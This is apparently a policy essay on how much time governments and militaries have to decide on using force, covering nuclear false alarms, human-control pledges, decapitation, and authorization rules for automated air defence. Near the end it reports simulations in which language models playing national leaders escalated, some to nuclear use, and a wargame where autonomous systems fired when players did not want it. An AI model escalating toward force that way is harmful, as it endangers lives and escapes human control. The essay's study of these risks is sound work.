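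In 1983 the Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted a report of five missiles, partly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more. His reasoning was sensible, but it could have failed against a small first wave aimed at Soviet leaders. In 1995 Norway had told Russia about its rocket in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crews. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was already open when the alarm ended, though specialists disagree about how close Russia came to deciding to launch.

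The main American safeguard is to require confirmation from two kinds of sensor, such as an infrared satellite and a radar. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) describes this procedure, which appears in a declassified instruction from 2011. The rule is looser for shorter-range attacks on troops abroad, where commanders accept more false reports to get earlier warning. This makes sense when the usual response is to take shelter.

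Requiring both sensors to report an attack screens out most false alarms if the sensors fail independently. Suppose a satellite gives one false alarm a year, a radar gives one a month, and each lasts ten minutes. The two would overlap about once in 2,200 years. But the American errors of 1979 and 1980 arose in computers that handled warning data, so they could have misled everyone who relied on those computers. People caught the errors by checking the sensors directly.

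Adding a second sensor also doesn't correct the error when a real rocket is mistaken for an attack, because both sensors would correctly detect the rocket. In March 1980, for example, the United States detected launches near the Kuril Islands, in the Soviet far east. One missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so the Pentagon convened a threat conference (Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). In such cases, advance notice of launches and time to watch the flight path help more than another sensor.

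Chambers and colleagues point out that officers recognised every past false missile warning before a president had to decide. However, most of these alarms came when an attack seemed unlikely. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the American alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

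AI could weaken the check that worked in 1979 and 1980. Falcone and colleagues worry that machine-learning tools may show operators a verdict without the raw data, and that real attacks are too rare to train or test such tools properly. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Chinese specialists are interested in merging sensor data and optimistic that AI can recognise false alarms, which could similarly undermine the use of separate sensors. AI could still help by comparing a warning with known test schedules or spotting a faulty message, as long as operators can still see what each sensor detected.

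### Promises to keep humans in control

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

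The American promise of 2022 is broader than the Lima statement with China. It covers actions that inform the decision to use nuclear weapons, which should include assessing a warning, while the Lima statement covers only the decision. A government could let software judge whether an attack was real, give its leader two minutes to approve the recommended response, and still claim to have kept the Lima promise.

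Both are political commitments, so a later government can abandon them without breaking a treaty. The Lima statement did not provide for inspections or define human control, and Russia was not a party to it. In December 2024, Congress gave the principle a stronger basis in the United States with a law stating that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. But the law is a statement of policy and sets no minimum time for a decision.

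China may be keeping its side of the commitment anyway. The Jamestown Foundation thinks China is unlikely to maintain an automated retaliation system as part of its early-warning counterstrike. But outsiders cannot easily verify this, because the same satellites, computers and missiles could support either a launch ordered by a leader or an automated one.

Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states share their procedures for assessing missile warnings, as a minimum step towards preventing a nuclear war by mistake. They could do this without revealing where their submarines are or how to defeat their sensors. An exchange could cover how many independent sensors must agree, who can cancel an alarm, and how a neighbour should announce a rocket launch so that the notice reaches the radar crew.

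## The decision to go to war

A president facing incoming nuclear missiles may have minutes to decide how to respond, but governments have usually taken days or weeks to go to war. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 began, the United States made three decisions at very different speeds. The first hijacked airliner hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. Between 10:10 and 10:15, Vice President Dick Cheney authorized fighters to shoot down hijacked aircraft, but the last one had already crashed. Congress authorized retaliation after three days, and American forces began bombing Afghanistan after 26 days. Eighteen months after the attacks, the United States invaded Iraq, which had played no part in them.

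Cheney had to decide within minutes because he was trying to repel an attack under way. Congress's decision to approve retaliation and the decision to invade Iraq, which started a new war, were not that urgent.

### What the law allows

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A government may therefore repel an attack at once, as long as it reports this to the Security Council. Once the attack is over, most lawyers accept further force only if the state needs it to prevent more attacks, not as punishment alone. A government that wants to retaliate lawfully therefore has to establish who attacked and whether they are likely to attack again.

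Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before an attack arrives. Those who think it may often cite Daniel Webster, then US secretary of state, who wrote in 1841 that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A government that debates a strike for two weeks will struggle to meet that test. Some lawyers instead ask whether the state has reached its last real chance to stop the attack, a point close to the end of the decision window.

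The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. An early draft gave it the power to "make" war, and the drafters changed the word partly to leave the president free to repel sudden attacks. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities must tell Congress within 48 hours and generally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. Presidents have often gone further than repelling attacks. Truman fought in Korea without asking Congress to authorize the war, and Trump attacked Iran in 2026 without first seeking the agreement of Congress or American allies, as Kellman and Amiri (2026) report.

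### How long past decisions took

| Case | Clock starts | Time to decision | Time to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Japanese attack | 27 h to the declaration of war | 8 weeks to the first American carrier raids |
| Korea, 1950 | North Korean invasion | 2 days to order air and naval support, over 5 to commit ground troops | 10 days to the first American ground battle |
| Cuba, 1962 | Kennedy learns of Soviet missiles | 5 days to choose a blockade | 8 days to the start of the blockade |
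| Israel, 1967 | Egypt closes the Straits of Tiran | 12 days to the cabinet's vote for war | 13 days to the Israeli attack |
| Israel, 1973 | Firm warning of an attack that day | over 5 h to reject a first strike and mobilise | 10 h to the Egyptian and Syrian attack |
| United States, 2001 | First airliner hits | 3 days to Congress's authorization | 26 days to the bombing of Afghanistan |
| Iran, 2026 | Israel proposes a joint war | 16 days to Trump's order | under 10 h more to the first strikes |

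After Pearl Harbor, getting ships and aircraft into position took much longer than deciding to fight. The Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan about four and a half hours after the attack began, without waiting for Congress. Gunners in the harbour had already fired back without waiting for orders from Washington. The most damaging delay came before the attack. An army radar crew detected the Japanese aircraft about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell, but the officer who took the call assumed the planes were American bombers.

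Waiting did harm in Korea, where Seoul fell on the fourth day of the invasion. But the first American ground force to fight there had only about 500 soldiers, and North Korean tanks drove through its position. If Truman had sent the soldiers on the first day, they would have arrived sooner but with the same weak weapons.

Waiting changed President Kennedy's decision in the Cuban missile crisis. On the first day, he and most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike. Five days later he chose a blockade, even though Soviet crews were still working to get the missiles ready. American officials did not know that Cuba already held short-range nuclear weapons and about 40,000 Soviet troops, several times their estimate. An early strike followed by an invasion could have started a nuclear war.

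Kennedy also put off a retaliation his advisers had planned. They had agreed to attack any anti-aircraft site that shot down an American reconnaissance plane. When a missile killed a U-2 pilot on 27 October, Kennedy did not order the attack, and the next day the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the nuclear missiles from Cuba. Soviet officers in Cuba had shot down the plane without Moscow's permission, so immediate retaliation would have been a response to a decision Khrushchev had not made.

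### How Trump decided to attack Iran

The fullest account of the 2026 decision is a New York Times reconstruction based on anonymous interviews, which The Irish Times published as *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026). On 11 February, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, proposed a joint war on Iran to President Trump at the White House. American intelligence analysts assessed the plan overnight and concluded that the two countries could kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and cripple its forces, but that the hoped-for uprising and change of regime were unrealistic.

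Over the next two weeks, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that a war would use up scarce interceptors and that Iran might block the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route. Trump expected Iran to give in before that happened. Several advisers said he had effectively made up his mind weeks before he gave the order.

Military preparations had begun before Netanyahu's visit. In the Department of War briefing transcript *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, Caine said forces had spent 30 days moving into the region and that some of the planning had taken years. The wait was partly useful to the attackers because negotiations with Iran gave the United States extra time to move those forces.

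The decision had no real deadline until the end, when intelligence showed that Khamenei and other leaders would hold a daytime meeting above ground, where an air strike could kill them together. After the final White House meeting, on the evening of 26 February, Trump had until 4 p.m. the next day to decide, and he gave the order at 3:38.

If the attackers had missed that deadline, they would have lost a rare chance to kill Iran's leaders, but the delay would not have exposed the United States to an attack it could otherwise have stopped. According to Newsday (2026), administration officials told congressional staff that US intelligence did not suggest Iran was about to strike first. Netanyahu argued that Iran would build more missiles and better protect its nuclear programme if the allies waited. That risk was plausible, since Iran could build missiles faster than the United States could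 build interceptors, but it would have grown over months. Trump's negotiators told him that a deal would also take months.

Another week probably would not have changed Trump's mind, because he had already heard the main objections. Secrecy may have done more harm than haste. The small planning group left out the treasury and energy secretaries, who later had to manage a huge disruption to oil supplies. Including them would not have required a delay.

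In May, Trump said he had been "an hour away" from ordering new strikes when he held off. He did so partly because Gulf leaders feared Iranian retaliation against their oil facilities, according to Axios' *Trump held meeting on Iran war plans after pausing attack* (2026). Officials told Axios that he had not decided to strike, so his remark may be a poor guide to how close the attack was.

### Whether fear of surprise forces haste

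The political scientist Richard Betts found in *Surprise Attack* (1982) that victims of surprise attacks had usually received warnings. They lost time because leaders doubted the evidence, feared provoking the enemy or had already acted on earlier false alarms. Faster sensors would not have removed these doubts. This weakens a common argument for fast decisions, that a government expecting an attack must strike first or suffer a crippling blow.

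Betts's findings support preparing forces early, while the warning is still uncertain. A government can send called-up soldiers home, but it cannot undo a first strike. However, preparations may frighten the other side. In 1914, Russia's mobilisation threatened a German war plan that depended on defeating France before Russia was ready. Germany's leaders felt they had only days, largely because their military staff had prepared no slower plan.

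Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) examined how often fear of a surprise attack has led states to start wars. Reiter counted a war as pre-emptive if the attacker started it mainly because it expected to be attacked very soon. This excludes preventive wars, in which a state attacks because it fears growing weaker over the years. He found three pre-emptive wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and Israel's attack in 1967. History News Network's *Calculating The Risk Of Preventive War* likewise notes few examples other than 1967.

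Reiter's explanation is mainly political. A state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose allies it will need, so leaders often hold back even when they expect an attack. In two of his three cases, leaders also took time to deliberate. China's leaders debated for more than two weeks in October 1950 before their troops crossed into Korea, and Israel's cabinet took 12 days to decide.

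There are good reasons to be cautious about the count:

- **Motives are hard to separate.** Some historians think Germany's leaders in 1914 mainly feared Russia's future strength, which would make the war preventive. Menachem Begin, a member of Israel's cabinet in 1967, later said that Egypt's troop movements did not prove it was about to attack.
- **Leaders exaggerate threats.** Trump and his aides made false claims about how imminent the Iranian threat was, according to a New York Times account in The News International. By Reiter's definition, the 2026 war looks preventive.
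- **The count covers only wars.** It leaves out crises in which leaders feared an attack and did not strike. Three wars from 10 such crises would mean that fear led to war 30 percent of the time. Three from 300 would make it 1 percent.
- **Rare wars can be terrible.** The First World War killed millions, and a single pre-emptive nuclear war could kill far more.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), James Fearon tests a related idea, that war is more likely when attacking is easier than defending. He calls the European evidence "decidedly mixed". Two patterns support the idea. Neighbours have fought far more often than states without a shared border, and the great powers have avoided war with one another since nuclear weapons appeared. But neighbours also have more to quarrel about, so the first pattern may have little to do with fear of surprise attack.

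These studies suggest that fear of a surprise attack does not usually force a government into war within hours. They are weaker evidence about a future crisis in which each side could destroy most of the other's forces in minutes.

### Israel's choices in 1967 and 1973

In May 1967, Egypt moved troops into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel's generals wanted to attack quickly, but the cabinet waited while diplomats sought American help. The wait kept much of the workforce in uniform and gave Egypt time to sign a defence pact with Jordan. It also made Washington more willing to accept an Israeli attack. Israel still surprised Egypt on 5 June and destroyed most of its air force on the ground within hours.

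Before dawn on 6 October 1973, a trusted source warned Israel that Egypt and Syria would attack that evening. The chief of staff, David Elazar, wanted to bomb Syria first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because she expected to need American help and thought Israel would not get that help if it fired first. She approved a large mobilisation at about 9:20 a.m. The attack came at 2 p.m., four hours earlier than the source had said.

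More than 2,600 Israelis died in the war, and Meir's decision not to strike first may have added to that number. But Elazar's proposed strike might have achieved much less than Israel's 1967 strike. Clouds had forced planners to switch targets from Syria's air-defence missiles to its airfields, and the strike would not have touched the Egyptian army crossing the Suez Canal. A major American airlift of weapons began eight days into the war, which partly supports Meir's reasoning that striking first would put American help at risk.

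Israeli reservists needed a day or more to reach the front in strength, but military intelligence kept calling war unlikely until the final hours. Calling up the reserves two days earlier would probably have helped more than deciding five hours faster that morning, and Israel could have reversed the call-up if no attack came.

### Preparing for the death of a leader

A decapitation strike can leave forces intact with nobody authorized to command them. A government that fears this can hide or disperse its leaders, name successors, let commanders act without new orders, or automate part of the response.

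In the late 1950s, US President Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach the president. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson kept versions of this arrangement. From 1961 to 1990, the Air Force kept a command aircraft in the air at all times, with a general on board, so that an attack on headquarters would not kill everyone able to pass on a launch order.

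The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand". According to the former Soviet officials David Hoffman interviewed for *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a deep bunker would gain the authority to launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a version without the officers, but these accounts say the leadership rejected it. A Russian missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, though outsiders cannot check how it works today.

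Perimeter could make a hasty war less likely, because a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even if the leadership is killed has less need to launch on warning. But the system might classify an accidental explosion combined with a communications failure as an attack, and the officers in the bunker would then be the last check.

North Korea adopted a law in September 2022 that puts nuclear weapons under Kim Jong Un's sole command. If an attack endangers that command system, the law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. Officers could carry out the plan, so "automatically" need not mean that a computer fires the missiles. Either way, the law serves as a warning to enemies that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation. It also makes a false report of Kim's death, or a conventional strike that cuts communications, much more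 dangerous.

### What the strikes on Iran's leaders did

Israel attacked Iran's military leadership on 13 June 2025. The commanders of the Revolutionary Guards' air force had gathered in a bunker to coordinate a response, but Israel knew the bunker's location, according to Axios' *How Israeli spies and pilots crippled an Iranian counterstrike* (2025). An Israeli official said there was "nobody to give the order" for an immediate response, according to Iran International's *Israeli covert ops and airstrikes crippled Iran’s ability to respond swiftly*.

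On 28 February 2026, strikes killed Khamenei and about 40 senior figures. The table compares the first days of the 2025 and 2026 wars. The 2025 data come from Parry, Carl and Ganzeveld (2025), in *Iran Update Special Edition*, and the Institute for the Study of War (2025). Most of the 2026 data come from the Institute for the Study of War (2026).

| | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme leader | survived | killed |
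| First retaliation | drones after about 6 h, ballistic missiles after about 18 h | ballistic missiles after about 3 h |
| Missile attacks on Israel | first two waves under 100 missiles in total, at least 7 impacts | 20 barrages, reportedly of 2 to 4 missiles each, at least 2 impacts |
| Replacement of leaders | Khamenei named three top commanders the same day | new supreme leader after 8 days |

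Iran fired missiles much sooner in 2026, even though it had lost Khamenei, who had the final say over its policy. Before the war, it had arranged for successors and authorized units across the country to act. Khamenei ordered four levels of successors for the officials he appointed (Annahar, *Iran's supreme leader's inner circle mobilizes for war and leadership succession scenarios*). The Revolutionary Guards have headquarters in all 31 provinces, each with a commander who can keep fighting when cut off from Tehran (RFE/RL). Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said units were following "general instructions given to them in advance" (The Irish Times (2026)).

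Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) argues that Iran put this "mosaic defence" system fully into effect only in 2026, and that the system let Iran keep fighting despite heavy losses. The comparison supports that argument, but other causes may have contributed to the difference between the two years. In 2025, Israeli drones and aircraft disabled many missile launchers near the start of the fighting, so new orders could not have produced a full response. Parry and colleagues think the commanders' deaths may also have contributed to the delay. In 2026, the American build-up gave Iran weeks to prepare.

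Firing faster did not make the attack more effective. Small barrages are easier to intercept than one large salvo, which requires many units to fire together. The Institute for the Study of War attributes the weak response in 2026 mainly to strikes on launchers and missile bases. Poor coordination could also have weakened it, and there is not enough public evidence to distinguish between the two explanations.

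The killings probably weakened political control more than they slowed Iran's firing. When drones hit the Omani port of Duqm on the second day, Araghchi said the attack was "not our choice" (The Jerusalem Post). Oman had been hosting Iran's talks with the United States, so Araghchi had a motive to disown the strike even if Tehran had ordered it. But Rinder and Tabatabai (2026), in *Will the War Change Iran's Way of War?*, also conclude that the killings made coordination and coherent decisions harder without causing obvious paralysis. In July, a newspaper linked to the Revolutionary Guards complained that Araghchi had revealed that he had no contact with the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei (Abedi, 2026, *Araghchi interview draws fire from Iran hardliners*).

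The strikes also failed to bring down the government. The clerical regime and the Revolutionary Guards were still in power in May, according to The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* (2026).

### Spreading authority among many people

Whether shared authority protects a state from decapitation depends on how many people must agree. Suppose an attack gives each of five officials a 60 percent chance of dying or losing contact, independently of the others.

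| Who can give the order | Chance that nobody can give a valid order |
|---|---|
| One named official | 60% |
| Any one of the five | 8% |
| Any three of the five together | 68% |
| All five together | 99% |

The three-of-five rule works well when officials are asleep or travelling, but here it does worse than relying on one named official, because it is safer only if each official is more likely than not to survive. If all five meet in one bunker, a single bomb can make every rule in the table fail. Iran had named successors and delegated authority, but its leaders still gathered in one place.

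When any one of five people can act alone, a decision can be made quickly, even if the other four have been killed. However, this increases the risk of a mistaken or unauthorized order. If each person has a 1 percent chance a year of giving one, the combined risk is about 5 percent a year. A line of succession lowers this risk because only one person holds the authority at a time, but the next in line must find out whether those above are dead, which can be slow when communications are down.

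A state can also divide authority by type of decision. Local commanders can repel attacks or carry out limited retaliation under orders given in advance, while only a group of leaders can start or widen a war. In Iran in 2026, for example, units fired within hours, while choosing a new supreme leader took eight days. But a local commander's retaliation can itself widen the war, such as by hitting a country that had stayed out.

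Forces acting on delegated authority may also be hard to stop. If units are cut off and following old instructions, a government that agrees to a ceasefire must first reach them and convince them that the order is genuine. In June 2025, when Khamenei was still alive, Iran did stop its attacks, firing its last wave minutes before the ceasefire.

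## Writing authorization rules that fit the time available

Before the 2026 war, Iran told its units what to do if they lost contact with Tehran. An authorization rule has to include such instructions and specify what the approval covers, when it ends and who may suspend it.

### Rules for seconds, minutes and hours

| | Seconds | Minutes | Hours or longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | a commander, in advance | one named person on duty, with a named deputy | several people using different information |
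| Scope | one type of incoming weapon in a small area | one target, or a group the approver can see | one target at a stated place and time |
| Expiry | end of the raid, or a set number of minutes | loss of the track, or a few minutes | when the intelligence reaches a set age |
| Who may suspend it | anyone on watch | anyone on watch | any approver, or anyone with new evidence |
| If nobody answers | fire within the limits | ask the deputy, then hold fire | hold fire |

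When only seconds remain, it is defensible for guns to fire without an answer from their supervisor because a commander has already authorized them to fire within set limits. If they stopped whenever the supervisor didn't respond, an attacker could disable the defence by killing that person or jamming their communications. A contact outside the limits sets off an alarm, but the guns don't fire. The commander who set the limits is mainly responsible for shots fired without the supervisor's answer. The Cipher Brief similarly argues that when operators can't verify a machine's decision, more of the responsibility falls on the people who built, tested and authorized it.

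When minutes are available, a weapon should hold fire if a request to fire goes unanswered. The lack of an answer is no evidence about the target, and holding fire usually loses only an opportunity to strike. One person should be accountable, because two may each assume that the other is checking. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would give the defense secretary 90 days to issue rules on a clear chain of command for weapons that use AI to choose or recommend targets. If holding fire would leave people undefended, a force can combine this rule with advance authorization, which would then cover an unapproved contact once it gets close enough.

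When hours are available, a strike has to wait until every required approver has answered, because waiting does little harm and nobody can undo a strike. If the rule instead let a strike go ahead unless someone objected, it could go ahead just because too few reviewers were available to object.

Two cases don't fit the table. Software can isolate an office computer without human approval even when there are hours to decide, because a technician can reconnect it. A nuclear launch on warning has to wait for the president's order even when only minutes remain, because a mistake could start a nuclear war.

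Anyone on watch should be able to stop the firing, but only the accountable person should be able to restart it. A mistaken halt can be dangerous during an attack, so each halt should cover only the sector where someone has seen a friendly aircraft.

### A base under drone attack

Suppose a base has guns that reach 1.5 km and interceptor drones with cameras. It expects propeller-driven drones flying at 50 metres per second. Its standing order might read:

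1. The base commander signs this order, which lasts 30 days. It permits no firing until the duty air-defence officer declares a raid.
2. The officer may declare a raid when the regional radar network, or two different kinds of sensor at the base, report drones heading this way. A declaration lasts 20 minutes. The officer may renew it, giving a written reason.
3. From 5 km to 1.5 km away, the officer approves interceptors against a group of contacts, and their operators check each target on camera. If the officer doesn't answer within 15 seconds, the deputy decides. If neither answers, the interceptors stay on the ground.
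4. Within 1.5 km, the guns fire automatically at contacts that are heading for the base below 300 metres, slower than 250 km/h, and giving no friendly reply. They never fire into the helicopter corridor to the east.
5. Anyone on watch, including the control tower, can stop the guns in a sector by calling "cease fire". Only the officer or the deputy can restart them.
6. When the declaration expires, the guns only sound alarms.
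7. Within 24 hours, someone from outside the air-defence crew reviews the logs. If a gun fired outside its limits or after a cease-fire call, automatic fire stays off until the commander signs a new order.

At 02:00 the regional network reports 30 contacts 30 km away. The officer declares a raid at 02:01 and tells a medical helicopter to stay clear. The contacts come within 5 km at about 02:08. The officer approves interceptors against 29 of them and leaves out one that has turned away. An operator recognises one of the 29 as a friendly reconnaissance drone and calls off the interceptor.

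At 02:09:30 the surviving drones cross the 1.5 km line, 30 seconds from the base, and the guns open fire. At 02:12 the tower sees the helicopter approaching from the north, outside its corridor, and stops the northern gun. No second wave comes, so the declaration expires at 02:21.

The reviewer checks how long the gun kept firing after the tower's call and whether the officer had any evidence for the group approval beyond the software's label. The base should also keep some interceptors to cover the corridor, because an attacker who learns that the guns never fire into it will send drones that way.

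Requiring a declared raid makes the order much safer. At the rates assumed earlier (one friendly aircraft an hour and one mistake in 100), ten 20-minute declarations in a month carry about a 3 percent risk of at least one mistaken attack. Keeping automatic fire enabled for all thirty days would make one almost certain.

### What a longer window costs

Earlier warning of slow, noisy drones can be cheap. In 2024 General James Hecker, then head of US air forces in Europe, described a Ukrainian network of nearly 10,000 acoustic sensors that cost about $500 each, or $5 million in all. Detecting low-flying cruise missiles from far away costs much more. The US Army spent more than $2 billion on JLENS, a radar carried by tethered balloons.

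Hardening also gives people time, because they lose less by waiting. If aircraft are parked under concrete, guards can hold fire when they are unsure about a contact, because one small drone will probably not destroy a sheltered bomber. If a shelter costs $5 million and the aircraft inside costs $80 million, the shelter pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing the aircraft by more than about 6 percentage points. Similarly, a second communications link means that losing the first doesn't force a decision.

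A crew with more interceptors can fire first and keep deciding while the interceptor flies, if they can destroy it in flight. In the earlier ship example, the crew had 5 seconds to decide about the fast missile. If they fired as soon as the ship had a track, the interceptor would meet the missile after about 12 seconds. They would have 10 seconds to decide whether to abort, leaving 2 seconds for the command to take effect. Each false alarm would use up an interceptor, and a common naval type costs roughly $2 million. The method is also dangerous near friendly aircraft, whose crews may eject when they see a missile coming, as one did near the USS Gettysburg.

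The United States has few interceptors to spare for this. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* finds that operations in 2026 exposed "the insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks". It recommends about $92 billion more than the Pentagon requested for priorities that include munitions, counter-drone technology and missile defence. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to buy cheap munitions faster and run a pilot programme on air-defence interceptors.

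Rehearsal probably takes fewer resources than any of the other measures. Drilling a watch of 12 people for two hours a week takes 1,248 working hours a year, less than one full-time job. Rehearsal can remove delays unrelated to judgment, such as finding the right radio channel or working out who is in charge.

### How rules fail

Emergency exceptions tend to spread to slower decisions. A commander who may skip a review when a launcher is about to drive away may start skipping it for bridges. To catch this, the force can require commanders to state the deadline in every emergency approval, then check afterwards whether it was real. If emergency approvals rise from 5 to 40 percent of strikes while the share of moving targets stays the same, the exception has spread. The Pentagon's November instruction to record delayed and denied counter-drone requests as a "risk of inaction" doesn't cover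 hasty approvals, which a similar record would show.

An approval can also be too quick to involve any judgment. The Cipher Brief gives an example from outside AI. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems and hired American "digital escorts" to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts often didn't understand the changes, so they added little security even though they satisfied the security rule.

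A better test of whether a reviewer is checking properly than timing alone is to slip known errors into the queue and make sure that no weapon can act on them. Timing can mislead because an experienced operator can recognise a familiar alarm in two seconds. A reviewer who normally catches 80 percent of errors has about a 0.03 percent chance of missing five in a row, so one who does is almost certainly not checking properly. As a remedy, The Cipher Brief proposes slowing the system down or narrowing its task until a person can review it, or else admitting that the decision is autonomous and designing the controls for that.

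An automated early step can also settle a choice that a person appears to make later. A commander who chooses among three options from software may never learn what it left out. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that planners used to ask software for a way to strike a given target, and now also ask it which targets to attack and with what. He adds that a conventional planning staff has built-in checks because its members have different expertise, but that it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan.

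A force can measure this influence by giving two groups of reviewers the same files and hiding the software's recommendation from one group. If reviewers agree with the software 98 percent of the time when they see its recommendation and 70 percent when they don't, the recommendation is changing many of their decisions. Reviewers should also see a sample of the options the software rejected.

An enemy can create false urgency, using decoys or false radar tracks to push a crew into automatic mode, or a fake deadline to get a target approved without review. It can also exploit the default that applies when the approver doesn't reply. The enemy will jam the approver's radio if the default is to hold fire, and if the default is to fire, it may jam the radio and then trick the defence into shooting at an airliner. One warning sign is a growing number of emergencies declared when there is no attack.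 Exercises can reveal these weaknesses earlier if the opposing team knows the rules and tries to exploit them.

### Automated forces that set each other off

An automatic exchange of fire dies out if each shot provokes, on average, fewer than one shot in reply. If the average is 0.5, one accidental shot leads to about two shots in all, counting the first. At 0.9, it leads to about ten. Above 1, the exchange can grow until someone stops it or the ammunition runs out. If every shot provokes two more and each reply takes 10 seconds, the tenth round of replies comes after 100 seconds and consists of 1,024 shots.

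Shooting down an incoming missile gives the other side's machines much less to respond to than firing automatically at the ship that launched it. Advance authorization should therefore cover incoming weapons but not their launchers, as the base's order does by limiting its guns to contacts heading for the base. A cap on automatic shots also helps. If neither side's system can fire more than ten shots without fresh approval, an accident produces at most 20 automatic shots before a person has to decide.

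A wargame by the research organisation RAND shows how such an exchange could start. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a crisis in East Asia in which both sides have many autonomous systems. Players switched systems to autonomous mode early to show resolve. The systems then used force in a situation nobody had foreseen, when the players would not have wanted it. This was one game with imagined technology, so it can't show how likely such an outcome is.

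Simulations with language models suggest the same thing, though they test a different task. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each of five models play the governments of all eight countries in an invented world. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran newer models through 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of them. One model that showed restraint in open-ended games escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

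These models played national leaders, so the results provide little evidence about a ship's gun that follows fixed rules. They are a better warning about using AI advisers in a crisis, especially when an opponent has set a false deadline.

### The five-second minimum

In the group's paper *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The minimum would apply to attacks on people and on platforms such as boats and aircraft. It would exempt Trophy, guns that shoot down mortar shells, and other defences against incoming weapons, and commanders could waive it when operations required.

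Viteznik bases the number on studies of drivers taking over from automated cars, and reports that drivers understand almost nothing about the situation in under three seconds and keep improving until about seven. A separate study of combat identification found that position updates delayed by about ten seconds made identification worse. Because that study tested old data, it provides little evidence about the harm of waiting while the data stay current.

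The driver studies also suggest that five seconds is short, since the review discussed earlier found that drivers had a poor grasp of the traffic even after seven seconds. Viteznik imagines a naval officer who has no time to ask whether a radio signal came from the boat in the satellite picture, and five seconds wouldn't be enough to find out.

Viteznik's main example is the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. According to the article, the operator had less than ten seconds, but according to the British accident summary, the crew had about a minute. The proposed rule might not have applied anyway, because it excludes defences against incoming missiles, and Patriot had classified the jet as one. Defining the exclusion by measured speed, path and distance would be safer than relying on the machine's label.

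The minimum also measures elapsed time rather than time spent reviewing each recommendation. If 20 recommendations arrive together and all the timers run at once, an operator can approve the whole batch after five seconds, an average of a quarter of a second each. Running each reviewer's timers one after another would prevent this, but the twentieth target would then wait 100 seconds.

Viteznik acknowledges that a delay could give China or Russia an advantage if their systems fire at machine speed. The Cipher Brief goes further, arguing that the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person decides, and that rivals may not accept that limit.

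A five-second pause before firing rarely decides a fight. A force loses its chance to fire only if the enemy's weapon arrives during the pause. Suppose two ships 30 km apart detect each other at the same moment, and each has missiles that fly at 300 metres per second. If one ship fires immediately and the other waits five seconds, the second still fires 95 seconds before the first ship's missile arrives. A boat approaching at 20 metres per second would come 100 metres closer during the pause. The delay matters much more at very short range, where commanders would need a waiver of the pause.

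The proposal would therefore impose little burden, and it would stop the most obviously empty approvals, but taking five seconds doesn't prove that someone exercised judgment. For each type of decision, a force could instead list what the operator has to check, time trained operators doing it, and set the minimum time from the results.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress has not adopted a minimum decision time, but both chambers have drafted rules on human judgment for the annual defence policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June 2026. A motion to open debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke,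 2026) still compared the bill that the full House had passed with the Senate committee's draft.

The latest version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. The bill, which is not yet law, includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones. The human-judgment provisions described below come from the May and June drafts, and the final law may change or omit them.

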